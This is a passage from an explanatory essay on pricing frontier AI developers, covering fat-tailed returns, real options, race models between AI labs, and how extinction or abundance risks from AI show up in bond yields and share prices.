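The formula leaves a toll of 10 million at about 10 million but raises a toll of 3.6 billion, half the population, to about 5 billion. As y approaches 7.2 billion, z goes to infinity, so Cirillo and Taleb could fit z with the standard tools for fat tails that have no upper limit. They then reversed the formula to get a curve for y that ends at 7.2 billion and has a finite mean, which they call the shadow mean. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people on the rescaled measure, the shadow mean was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the historical average of 17.7 million.

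The table above cuts the distribution off at the ceiling. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, prefer the stretching method because a cut-off makes the probabilities drop abruptly and gives a higher mean, particularly when the index is below 1. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the stretching method to pandemics.

Taleb and Cirillo list company size among the possible uses of their formula, because a company's sales cannot exceed the economy's output. The formula is easy to apply to companies, but most of the conditions that made it work for wars are missing.

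The ceiling on war deaths is a population count. When Cirillo and Taleb raised it from 7.2 billion to 9 billion, the mean rose by only about 9%, to 40.4 million. The ceiling on a company's value, by contrast, depends on assumptions about growth and discounting. The earlier limit of $2,000 trillion, for a company that collects all world output, is 20 times the lower ceiling in the table. At a tail index of 0.63, that difference roughly triples the mean. Taxes, regulation or competition might also keep a company's value far below any limit set by world output, and no historical record shows at what level.

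Cirillo and Taleb also had hundreds of conflicts from which to estimate the tail. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of them, the tail index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 trials. There have not been hundreds of frontier AI developers from which to make a similar estimate. The method can show that a company's apparently infinite value is finite and that past averages probably understate it. But an analyst who needs a price would still have to supply the two most important inputs by judgment.

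### Does a large portfolio solve the problem?

An investor who buys many such companies may reply that the odds for any one of them don't matter much. If the mean return is finite and the companies succeed or fail independently, a large enough portfolio will return close to the mean, so the investor needs only a good estimate of that mean.

Othman's simulations support investing in many companies. An equal stake in all 1,808 AngelList investments beat 66% of randomly chosen portfolios of ten, before fees. Most small portfolios missed the few big winners. AngelList found that for each additional company an investor held, the median yearly return was 0.09 percentage points higher and the mean 0.07 points higher. If investors picked companies at random from a distribution with a finite mean, holding more of them would not raise the mean return. AngelList considers this pattern consistent with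 an infinite mean, but investors with many holdings may have had access to better deals.

With an infinite mean, the mathematical case for spreading money is even stronger. Chen and colleagues proved that for independent Pareto gains with an index of 1 or below, a more evenly spread portfolio has a better chance of exceeding every possible target above the minimum. At α = 1, a single company has a 50% chance of being worth more than twice the minimum and a 10% chance of exceeding ten times. Half-shares in two such companies have chances of about 64% and 11.5%. Even an investor who enjoys risk should therefore diversify, whereas with a finite mean, spreading money over similar companies only makes the result less variable. (For losses the conclusion reverses, as Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, recounts: sharing out infinite-mean losses makes every large total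 more likely.)

But diversifying doesn't necessarily make the average reliable, and there are only a few frontier AI developers to buy. By Taleb's figures for a tail index of 1.25, a portfolio of two independent companies still has 90% of the typical error of a single one, and a portfolio of 30 has 55%.

The companies' payoffs are also linked. Chen and colleagues show that spreading money across investments still helps when a single event triggers all the payoffs, as long as the sizes of those payoffs are independent, but it doesn't make the event more likely. Suppose each company pays off only after a technological breakthrough that has a 10% chance of happening. An investor who holds 100 such companies has a 90% chance of getting nothing if they all depend on the same breakthrough, but is almost certain to collect something if each depends on a different, independent one.

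Developers may also be rivals for a single prize. In that case, buying all of them guarantees a stake in the winner. But the contest will happen only once, and the investor still has to estimate how much the prize is worth.

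## Can real options methods handle an extreme upside and an irreversible loss?

An investor who cannot estimate how large the upside is might turn to option pricing, which uses an asset's market price to value the right to buy it. According to *Real Options Analysis*, Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977 for the use of this theory outside financial markets. The theory can give a finite value even when the upside has no limit, but only if that upside is already reflected in a market price.

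### Pricing an option by copying it

Suppose a company can enter a market one year from now by paying $120 million. Entry would give it a business identical to one that investors can buy today for $100 million. In a year that business will be worth either $300 million or $30 million. It pays no dividends in the meantime, and anyone can borrow or lend safely at 5%.

Committing today would lose $14.3 million, because the $120 million payment due in a year has a present value of $114.3 million and the business is worth $100 million. But a company that waits will enter only in the good case, where it gains $180 million, and will pay nothing in the bad one.

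To find out what this right is worth, an investor can build a copy of it:

1. Buy two-thirds of the traded business for $66.7 million, borrowing $19.0 million of that.
2. In the good case, sell the stake for $200 million and repay the loan, which has grown to $20 million. This leaves $180 million.
3. In the bad case, sell the stake for $20 million and repay the loan. This leaves nothing.

The copy costs $47.6 million and pays exactly what the option pays, so the option must be worth $47.6 million too. If the option sold for more, traders could sell it, buy the copy and keep the difference without risk.

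A shortcut gives the same answer. Find the weight q on the good case that makes the traded business worth its market price:

100 = [q × 300 + (1 − q) × 30] ÷ 1.05

This gives q = 0.278, and the option is worth 0.278 × 180 ÷ 1.05, or $47.6 million. Economists call q a risk-neutral weight, because someone who didn't mind risk and believed that q was the probability of success would value the business at $100 million.

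The actual probability of the good case may be very different from q. If it were 50%, the option's average payoff would be $90 million, or $85.7 million after discounting at 5%. But nobody should pay that much for the option, because they can replicate it for $47.6 million. The weight q already combines the probability with the stochastic discount factor, the value of a dollar in each state. An analyst who knows the market price doesn't need to know either one separately, which helps when the chance of success is unknown.

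### Raising the upside without limit

Now suppose the good case gets better and better while the business still costs $100 million today.

| Business value in the good case | Weight on the good case | Option value today |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 0.278 | $47.6 million |
| $1,000 million | 0.077 | $64.8 million |
| $10,000 million | 0.0075 | $70.8 million |
| Without limit | approaches 0 | approaches $71.4 million |

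The option's value levels off because the weight on the good case has to shrink as that case improves, or the business would be worth more than $100 million. The limit of $71.4 million is the price of the business minus the present value of the $30 million it is worth in the bad case.

The option can never be worth more than the $100 million that the business costs, even if the average payoff is infinite. Someone who owns the business has everything the option could deliver and doesn't have to pay the $120 million.

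The option is also worth at least the value of the business minus the present value of the entry cost, so if the business has no finite value, neither does the option. If the $100 million is an analyst's estimate rather than a market price, any error in it carries over to the option's value. With an estimate of $200 million, the same tree would give an option value of $114.3 million. If the value of the business comes from a DCF with an unstable terminal value, real options methods can't fix that instability.

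### When no market price is available

Without a market price, the analyst must return to averaging payoffs, and fat tails are again a problem. The standard option formula, Black–Scholes, assumes that log returns (the logarithm of the future price divided by today's) follow a normal distribution. Cassidy, Hamp and Ouyed (2009), in *Pricing European Options with a Log Student's t-Distribution*, found that a Student's t-distribution fits the daily returns of two American share indices much better than a normal distribution does, particularly in the tails. Its tails get fatter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. The best-fitting value was 2.65 for the Dow Jones and 3.24 for the S&P 500.

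With such a distribution, a call option (a right to buy at a fixed price) has an infinite expected payoff. With three degrees of freedom, for example, doubling a log return far out in the tail makes it about eight times less likely. But a log return of 5 multiplies the price by 148, one of 10 by about 22,000, and one of 20 by 485 million, so the gains soon grow far faster than their probabilities shrink. The same happens for any finite number of degrees of freedom, and the resulting price distribution has a fatter tail than any Pareto distribution.

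Cassidy and colleagues get a finite price by capping the asset's value. With five degrees of freedom and 40% volatility, the asset has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 10.6 times its median value and a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding 48 times that median. They suggest the best way to choose the cap may be "insight and agreement between parties".

The choice of cap hardly matters for ordinary shares, where raising it from 10.6 to 48 times the median increases the asset's average value by only about 1%. At 100% volatility, the caps for the same two probabilities are about 360 and 16,000 times the median, and moving from the lower cap to the higher one roughly doubles the average. A young AI company would be closer to the second case.

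Another solution is to choose a distribution with a thin upper tail. Carr and Wu (2003), in *The Finite Moment Log Stable Process and Option Pricing*, use stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent returns add up over time. Apart from the normal distribution, these all have at least one fat tail. If both tails of the log return are fat, the asset's average price is infinite, and call options may have infinite values too. Carr and Wu therefore set the skewness to its negative extreme. Large falls stay fairly likely, but the probability of large gains shrinks faster than under a normal distribution. The average price and the value of every call are then finite.

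They had good reason to do this for the S&P 500. In 62,950 option quotes from April 1999 to May 2000, options that pay off in a crash were expensive compared with options on large gains. This pattern did not fade at longer maturities, up to the two-year limit of the data. But for a frontier AI developer, their model would assume away the fat upper tail that attracts investors. McCulloch (2003), in *The Risk-Neutral Measure and Option Pricing under Log-Stable Uncertainty*, calls the skewness assumption "extreme".

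McCulloch's earlier approach, which Carr and Wu summarize, allows fat tails on both sides. The asset's average price is infinite, but marginal utility is low enough in the best states that the average of price times marginal utility is finite. That could in principle suit an AI boom that makes everyone rich, but the analyst would need to know how quickly marginal utility falls at levels of wealth nobody has observed.

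### What extinction removes

Pricing an option by copying it requires a tradable underlying asset, a hedge (a holding whose gains and losses offset the option's) and a later date on which the owner can still choose. Even an ordinary surprise can make the hedge fail. Suppose the business in the tree could be worth $1,000 million, $300 million or $30 million next year. No mix of the business and a loan matches the option in all three cases, and any option price between $47.6 million and $64.8 million is consistent with the market. Carr and Wu face the same difficulty because prices in their model jump. They choose among the possible sets of weights by fitting the prices of traded options.

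None of the three conditions holds for extinction. Nobody can buy or sell the survival of humanity, so it has no market price to start from. No hedge can compensate for the loss, because nobody would be left to collect the payment. And after extinction, nobody can abandon the project to limit the damage.

None of this changes the $47.6 million. If humanity dies out during the year, the option and its copy both become worthless, so they still match. As long as $100 million and 5% are observed market figures, the calculation holds whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 10%. A trader can use the result to price the option, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to run the risk.

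### The value of waiting

Environmental economists developed a way to value flexibility without a traded asset. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, studied decisions that cannot be undone, such as whether to develop wild land. Fisher (1997) sets out their argument with two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Developing the land in the first period rules out preserving it in the second, but a planner who preserves it in the first can still choose either.

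Suppose that in the second period development will be worth 60, while preservation will be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. A planner who uses averages compares 60 with 50 and sees no reason to wait. But a planner who waits to learn the value of preservation will get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80. In general,

value of waiting = average of the best choice after learning − best average without learning

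which here is 80 − 60 = 20. Developing now makes sense only if it brings at least 20 more in the first period than preservation does.

Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment applies similar reasoning to companies, and Fisher shows that the two approaches are formally equivalent. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) notes that most investments are largely irreversible and that companies can delay them to wait for new information. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) points out that the common rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs ignores the value of that delay. But Fisher stresses that a decision-maker who learns nothing by waiting gains nothing from it.

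The same reasoning can include extinction if someone puts a number on the loss. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and launching it brings society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of L if it isn't. A year of testing would show whether it is safe, at a cost of 5. Launching immediately is worth 90 − 0.1L on average. Testing first is worth 85 on average, because society then launches the system only if it is safe.

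If L is 1,000, launching immediately is worth −10. If L is a million, it is worth −99,910. Testing first is worth 85 in both cases. Since society could also choose never to launch and get zero, the opportunity to test is never worth more than 85. The expected loss from launching without testing, however, grows without limit as L rises.

This result depends on the test being perfect. If it catches only half of unsafe systems and society launches whatever passes, testing first is worth 85 − 0.05L. Once L exceeds 1,700, the test is no longer worth its cost, and society is better off never launching. Above 1,800, launching would be a mistake even if the system passed the test. So waiting can still have value without a market, but the decision now depends on L and the test's reliability, neither of which can be obtained from market prices.

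### Rivals who might not wait

A rival may take the opportunity while the decision-maker waits, a possibility the analysis so far has left out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reviews research on competing companies, which finds that fear of a rival can push a company to invest too early. If the technology is uncertain enough, though, both companies may still hold back.

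Tan adds a catastrophe that hits everyone. Two players compete to launch artificial general intelligence, and the winner takes the whole prize V. A launch costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The advantage of leading is πV − I, which doesn't depend on D. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.9 and D is 1,000. The leader can expect −20 and the follower −100. If D is 10,000, they can expect −920 and −1,000. Leading is better by 80 in both cases, so a player who expects the other to launch will launch first, even at an expected loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

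The catastrophe cancels out because Tan assumes that the follower faces an equally dangerous launch by the rival. If neither launched, both would get zero, which is better than −20. Tan justifies leaving this case out by treating the race as already under way and the rival's acceleration as the default. Tan also compares payoffs only at the moment of launch and leaves pricing the option to later research. The result shows how a race can make waiting useless, but it doesn't establish that real races work this way.

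In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that keep advancing their technology, which raises their profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends all profits forever. A company that stops does so permanently. It no longer adds to the risk, and it keeps earning from what it has built. Each company can see whether its rival has stopped. If they see this immediately, both stop at the latest when the percentage gain in profit from going a little further, with the rival's technology held fixed, no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster, so a greater danger restrains them.

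If news of a stop travels too slowly, however, both companies may keep going indefinitely, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each has too little confidence that its rival is rational. Partial improvements in monitoring can make things worse, because each company may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) identifies a related problem for AI companies, whose internal systems can be ahead of those they have released. A longer gap between the two lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to go slowly.

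The freedom to delay investment is worth little to an AI developer that would lose its market by waiting, so an analyst who treats that freedom as valuable is also making an assumption about the developer's rivals. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uncertainty about what AI will be able to do can reduce investment, but the model has a single planner and no competitors.

The developer's customers have options too. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) shows that when companies expect AI to improve faster, they may prefer to run a trial or wait rather than fully adopt today's systems. Expecting better models can therefore delay some of the revenue a developer hopes to earn from its current ones.

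### From Amazon to AI developers

The best-known attempt to value a fast-growing technology company this way is Schwartz and Moon's *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies* (2000), which valued Amazon at the end of 1999 by simulating 100,000 possible 25-year futures. Expected revenue growth started at 11% a quarter and drifted toward 1.5%, with random shocks along the way. Amazon went bankrupt if it ran out of cash, which happened in 27.9% of the simulations.

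The option in this model comes mostly from shareholders' limited liability. Greater uncertainty about growth makes the company more valuable because it adds more to shareholders' possible gains than to their possible losses. The uncertainty also raises average revenue directly, as in Pástor and Veronesi's account of the Nasdaq boom.

Schwartz and Moon valued Amazon at $5.46 billion and each share at $12.42, when the market price was $76.125. Amazon's shares rose far above even the market price over the next two decades, so in hindsight the model was badly wrong about Amazon, but one company is little evidence of how it would have done for internet companies in general.

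The model needs more than 20 inputs, and several of the most important rest on judgment:

- **Costs.** Amazon's past costs implied that it would never make a profit, so Schwartz and Moon assumed lower ones, with variable costs at 94% of revenue. At 95%, the company's value falls by a fifth.
- **Uncertainty about growth.** They inferred this from the volatility of Amazon's share price. Raising it by a tenth, from 3% to 3.3% a quarter, adds 15% to the value.
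- **The distant future.** They assumed that after 25 years Amazon would be worth ten times its yearly operating profit, so the option model still contains a terminal value.

Matching the market price would have required uncertainty about growth of 6% a quarter. The model would then have implied that Amazon's shares were almost twice as volatile as they actually were. Alternatively, it would have required a profit margin of 30% instead of 6%. The method at least shows what a buyer at $76 had to believe. *Rational Pricing of Internet Companies Revisited* (Schwartz and Moon, 2001) later added uncertain costs, future fundraising and capital spending, which made the model more realistic but required more inputs.

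Economics Online's *Real Options Theory* argues that Anthropic needs real options valuation because its newer products, such as coding agents and cybersecurity tools, are bets the company can expand if demand appears. The description is reasonable, but the article doesn't value any option. It also cites Amazon as a company whose price in the late 1990s far exceeded any DCF value. Schwartz and Moon's options model did not justify that price either.

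In *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026) value a Swiss startup that builds AI software for energy trading. They divide its next two years into four milestones, from a stable test version to a product with more than ten customers. For each milestone, they multiply the probability of reaching it by its estimated value and discount the result at 15% to 30% a year. After subtracting the CHF 15 million of seed capital and adding CHF 5 million for the existing team and technology, they arrive at CHF 100 million, the same valuation the startup was asking investors to accept.

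Kurz and colleagues regard the match as a sign of internal consistency and say that one case doesn't validate the method. But the inputs came from the startup's own plans. They converted expert scores into probabilities using what they call "illustrative priors", because nobody has long records of how often AI projects reach such milestones. Lowering or raising every probability by 10 percentage points changes the value to CHF 77 million or CHF 123 million, and about half of that range comes from the last milestone. Each milestone's value also includes opportunities that open up afterward, while the later milestones are added to the total separately, so some gains are counted twice unless the analyst divides them carefully.

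Their calculation is closer to a DCF with scenarios than to the option tree, since it uses chosen probabilities and discount rates instead of weights taken from a market price. Anthropic's shares have had a market price since trading began in November 2026, so traders can value options on them in the usual way. However, its unreleased products do not trade separately. An analyst could infer their value from the share price, but could not then use that value to check whether the share price is right.

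## How does a chance of human extinction enter the price of an asset?

Traders can price an option without knowing the chance of extinction because the market price of the underlying asset already includes whatever allowance investors make for it. The chance of extinction enters that price through the general rule, price = E[M × payoff], where M is the weight on a dollar in each future state.

After extinction nobody is left to spend a dollar, so M is zero in that state and the asset's payoff there, however large, adds nothing to its price. A contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is worth nothing today. Andrews and Farboodi allow for such states by assuming only that M is never negative.

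The first section priced three assets for a year that brings either a boom (M = 0.60) or a recession (M = 1.30) with equal probability. Adding a 2% chance of extinction leaves 49% each for the boom and the recession.

| Asset | Price with no extinction risk | Price with a 2% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bond | $95.00 | $93.10 |
| Share | $77.50 | $75.95 |
| Insurance policy | $112.50 | $110.25 |

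Every price falls by 2%, including that of the "safe" bond, so the share still costs 82% as much as the bond. Andrews and Farboodi show that, in general, the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the states in which M is above zero. An analyst can learn something about how investors see booms and recessions by comparing share and bond prices, but nothing about how likely they think extinction is.

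### A yearly chance of extinction

The loss grows with the wait. If the chance of extinction is h each year, the chance that anyone is alive to collect a payment in year t is (1 − h)^t. For small h, this is almost the same as adding h to the discount rate, so the constant-growth formula becomes

value ≈ D ÷ (r + h − g)

With a first payment D of $10, a discount rate r of 10% and growth g of 5%, a 1% yearly chance of extinction lowers the value from $200 to about $167. (Adding up the payments year by year gives $164.)

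| Yearly chance of extinction | Chance of extinction within a century | Value at 5% growth | Value at 9.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $200 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | $196 | $1,667 |
| 1% | 63% | $167 | $667 |
| 5% | 99% | $100 | $182 |

The fast-growing asset loses far more value because most of its value comes from the distant future. A chance of extinction can also make an infinite value finite. If growth equals the 10% discount rate, a 1% yearly chance of extinction reduces the value from infinity to $900. The value stays finite only if the risk is permanent. If humanity faces it for 50 years and is safe afterward, the value is infinite.

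Uncertainty about h makes distant payments more valuable. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. The chance of surviving a century is 90% in the first case and 13% in the second, an average of 52%. Averaging the two hazards first gives 1.05%, which implies only a 35% chance of survival. Gollier (2016) developed a general method for pricing assets under this kind of uncertainty, including uncertainty about the frequency of economic catastrophes and the trend and volatility of growth.

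An analyst who adds h to a market interest rate may be counting the same risk twice. In the simple formula from the second section, the interest rate is impatience plus γ times growth, where γ measures how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) treats the chance of extinction as extra impatience, so a 1% yearly chance raises the rate by about one percentage point. If investors already expect that much risk, the 10% rate includes it. An analyst who thinks extinction is more likely than other investors do should add only the difference between the two estimates, but that requires knowing theirs.

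### Abundance has the same effect

*Pricing Transformative AI*, the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, defines a date T after which owning assets no longer affects anyone's welfare. M takes its usual value before T and is zero afterward.

T could be the date when humanity dies out, or the date when the economy becomes so productive that everyone can have whatever they want. The paper calls these outcomes "doom" and "bliss". The formula uses only the date, so a 1% yearly chance of bliss also lowers the price of the $200 asset to about $167. There is therefore "no hope of telling the two apart" from asset prices.

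The best future that an AI developer's backers can imagine may therefore add nothing to its share price. If abundance is less complete, the effect depends on γ. Suppose AI makes everyone 100 times richer and also multiplies a company's payout by 100. If γ is 2, M falls by a factor of 10,000, so the payout adds only a hundredth as much to the price as it would without the boom. If γ is 1, it adds the same amount, and if γ is 0.5, it adds ten times as much.

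Educating Silicon's *Investing for the Singularity* applies this reasoning to a personal portfolio. It sets aside futures in which humanity goes extinct or an AI shares its wealth with everyone, since investment returns wouldn't matter in either case, and plans for one in which property rights and markets survive. In that future, companies that keep control of a superhuman AI could become "unimaginably valuable", and land might hold its value too. So investors in a frontier AI developer are paying for the upside in futures where AI makes its owners very rich and extra money is still useful.

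### Disasters that people survive

In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that fear of rare economic collapses could explain why shares earn so much more than safe bonds. Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006, using the wars and depressions of the twentieth century to estimate how often such collapses happen. In these disasters people lose much of their income but survive, so an extra dollar becomes more valuable to them.

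Suppose M is 0.95 in an ordinary year, γ is 4, and the chance of disaster next year is 1%. The bond in the table pays $1 to anyone who survives. The share pays $1 in an ordinary year, and in a disaster its payment falls by the same proportion as consumption.

| Disaster | M compared with an ordinary year | Bond price | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| Consumption falls by half | 16 times | $1.09 | $1.02 |
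| Consumption falls by 90% | 10,000 times | $95.94 | $10.44 |
| Consumption falls by 99% | 100 million times | about $950,000 | about $9,500 |
| Extinction | 0 | $0.94 | $0.94 |

When consumption might fall by half, the share becomes 7% cheaper than the bond. This is the effect that Rietz and Barro were looking for, and extinction doesn't produce it. (The share also costs more than it would without the disaster. This happens because γ is above 1, so the dollar's value rises by more than the payment falls.)

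The bond's price rises without limit as the disaster gets worse, but drops to 94 cents if the disaster kills everyone. It drops because M measures how much someone would want one more dollar, not how bad the situation is. A person left with 1% of their former income would want that dollar desperately, but after extinction there is nobody to want it.

Nobody would pay $950,000 for a bond that pays $1. People could store food instead, and a government whose economy had shrunk by 99% would probably not repay its debts. But even extremely unlikely disasters of this kind can largely determine the calculated price.

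### When expected marginal utility is infinite

Let x be the change in the logarithm of consumption between now and the date of a payment. If marginal utility is consumption to the power −γ, then M is proportional to e^(−γx), and the price of a safe bond depends on the average of that quantity. When x follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average is

E[e^(−γx)] = e^(−γμ + γ²σ²/2)

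which is finite. In 2001 the econometrician John Geweke pointed out that small changes to the distribution can make such averages infinite. The Student's t-distribution, which gave call options an infinite expected payoff in the previous section, has the same effect here through its lower tail. As x falls, M eventually grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so the average is infinite for any positive γ and any finite number of degrees of freedom.

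Weitzman (2007), in *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles*, explained why investors might face such a distribution even if growth really is normal. They don't know its true volatility and have to estimate it from a limited history. Averaging normal distributions over the volatilities that fit the data produces a Student's t. Longer records raise the degrees of freedom, but never to infinity. An earlier draft, Weitzman (2005), in *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"*, used the extra fear this creates to account for the high return on shares, the low riskless rate and the volatility of share prices, all with one adjustable number. (Weitzman later built what became known as the dismal theorem, about catastrophic climate change, on the same mathematics.)

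The infinity comes entirely from outcomes in which consumption is almost zero. If x is −10, someone who used to spend $50,000 a year has $2.27 a year to live on. Nobody could survive on that, so the correct M for such a world is zero. Setting M to zero below some subsistence level makes the average finite, but the result can depend heavily on the level chosen. With γ = 4, M can reach 160,000 times its normal value if people can survive on 5% of present consumption, and 6.25 million times if they can survive on 2%. The estimate is then unstable because nobody knows the probability of a disaster that brings humanity just short of extinction.

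### AI shares as insurance against AI

A milder disaster might matter more for AI companies. AI could make the economy richer while leaving most people poorer, because it replaces their work and the gains go to others. AI shares would then pay the most when ordinary investors needed the money, like an insurance policy. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, builds a pricing model on this idea. (This is Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve, not the Chen who studied diversification.)

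In the model, a typical household can buy listed shares but not founders' stakes or other private holdings in AI companies. Each year there is a probability p of a singularity, meaning a sudden jump in what AI can produce. With probability ξ, the singularity kills everyone. Otherwise total consumption is multiplied by 1 + η, the household's share of it by φ, and a company's dividends by Γ. The price of the company's shares is then

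price ÷ yearly dividend = A ÷ (1 − A)

where

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ]

and β is the discount factor for impatience. The first term in the square brackets covers years without a singularity, and the second covers singularities that people survive. Extinction has no term of its own. The price is finite only if A is below 1, which plays the same role here as keeping growth below the discount rate in a DCF.

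In Chen's main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half and halves the household's share. The household's consumption so falls by a quarter, and with γ = 4 an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to it. AI companies' dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level, and other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price ÷ dividend, AI shares | Price ÷ dividend, other shares |
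|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

In Chen's model, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares when the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the ratio falls to 1.7, because the chance of a singularity that people survive drops to 0.8%, and only those singularities raise the price of AI shares relative to other shares. The prices are close to those for a 0.8% chance of a singularity with no extinction, and the remaining 0.2% chance of extinction lowers the prices of both kinds of shares slightly. This fits the earlier result that extinction lowers the prices of all assets with the same payment date equally.

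Chen calculated these ratios step by step because the formula gives too high a price for AI shares. It multiplies AI dividends by 3.2 again at every later singularity, which can't happen once AI companies pay most of the economy's dividends. At a 1% chance of a singularity, the formula would give a ratio of about 76 instead of 26.5.

In a more extreme example, total consumption rises tenfold, but the household's share shrinks so much that its own consumption halves. Although this loss is only partial, A then exceeds 1 and no finite price exists. The result depends on singularities recurring forever. If only one could happen, AI shares would trade at roughly 160 times their dividends under the same assumptions.

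AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper. Chen wrote the specification, a set of tests and the preface, chose the best of five drafts and corrected some errors by hand. In the preface, Chen warns that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. According to the proposition, households may block AI development even when good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. Chen also notes that it would be cleaner to leave consumption after extinction undefined than to set it to zero, as the agents did. Putting zero consumption into the formula for marginal utility makes M infinite instead of zero.

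Neither problem affects the pricing result, but there is little evidence yet that the effect is large in practice. The paper mentions that the Nasdaq index, which is heavy in AI and technology companies, has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Faster profit growth could also explain the difference.

### What interest rates suggest about investors' beliefs

Since relative prices don't show how likely investors think extinction is, researchers have turned to the level of interest rates. A safe bond's price is the average of M, discounted to today. Its yield (the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until it is repaid) rises when the price falls. Greater fear of extinction should therefore raise yields, and so should faster expected growth.

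Chow and colleagues find evidence of the effect of growth in data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When long-term interest rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. They caution that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries give similar results.

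Growth would also raise interest rates much more than extinction risk would. In one of their examples, the interest rate after inflation is 2% when consumption grows by 1% a year, and 31% when AI raises growth to 30%. They also mention a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is about 0.35% a year, which would raise interest rates by only about a third of a percentage point. Low interest rates are therefore much better evidence that investors don't expect an AI boom than that they don't fear extinction.

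Even a boom may not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that if AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable and rates need not rise with growth. Rates could also rise for reasons other than growth or danger. In a model by Maresca, people compete to build up wealth before powerful AI arrives because wealth will determine who controls the AI, and this competition alone can raise one-year rates to 10–16%.

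Andrews and Farboodi look at changes in yields instead of their level. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Around these dates, yields on US government bonds of some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Many other things moved bond markets in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi ran three tests of whether the falls could be chance:

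- They replaced the release dates with random dates from the same calendar years, 5,000 times. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, falls as large as the real ones would be unusual (p = 0.039, after correcting for the number of bonds tested). Over 30 days on each side, they would be less so (p = 0.132).
- They kept the release dates and shifted the series of yields by up to 199 trading days. The evidence was weaker, with p-values of 0.080 and 0.150.
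- They compared each change in yields with the change in forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of when general AI would arrive. Over the shorter window, yields fell more when forecasters moved the date closer (p = 0.003), but over the longer window there was no clear relationship.

They found significant falls only around the 17 releases that brought the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI closer, and no significant change around the other 13.

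Andrews and Farboodi interpret the falls using a simple model in which T arrives with the same probability each year after the first ten years. If the falls came entirely from changes in that probability, the average release lowered the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.098 percentage points. If they came entirely from changes in expected growth, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming γ is 2. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that changes in uncertainty about growth played a role.

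The figure for extreme outcomes is hard to believe. It implies that the annual chance of extinction or limitless abundance fell by a total of 2.93 percentage points over 30 releases. Unless other news raised the chance between releases, investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.93% a year, or about 59% over 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi also tested this explanation with their result about relative prices. If only the chance of these outcomes had changed, ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds that mature on the same date should have moved together in price. At long maturities, ordinary bonds rose more, so something else must have changed as well.

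They also discuss explanations in which AI progress is good news for growth:

- **Unequal gains.** AI may enrich people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds expect to lose income. The second group then wants to save more. This is the mechanism in Maresca's 2026 model.
- **A flood of savings.** Wealthy households save a larger part of their income. If they receive most of the gains from AI, their savings push interest rates down.
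- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds less risky. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

Chen's model allows another explanation for the fall in yields. In its main example, each percentage point added to the yearly chance of a singularity that people survive lowers the riskless rate by about 2.2 points, because people want to save in case they lose income. A fall of 0.098 points could therefore reflect either of two nearly opposite changes in investors' beliefs about AI. They may have become less worried about extinction, or they may have come to think that a singularity that would make them poorer was about 0.045 points more likely per year.

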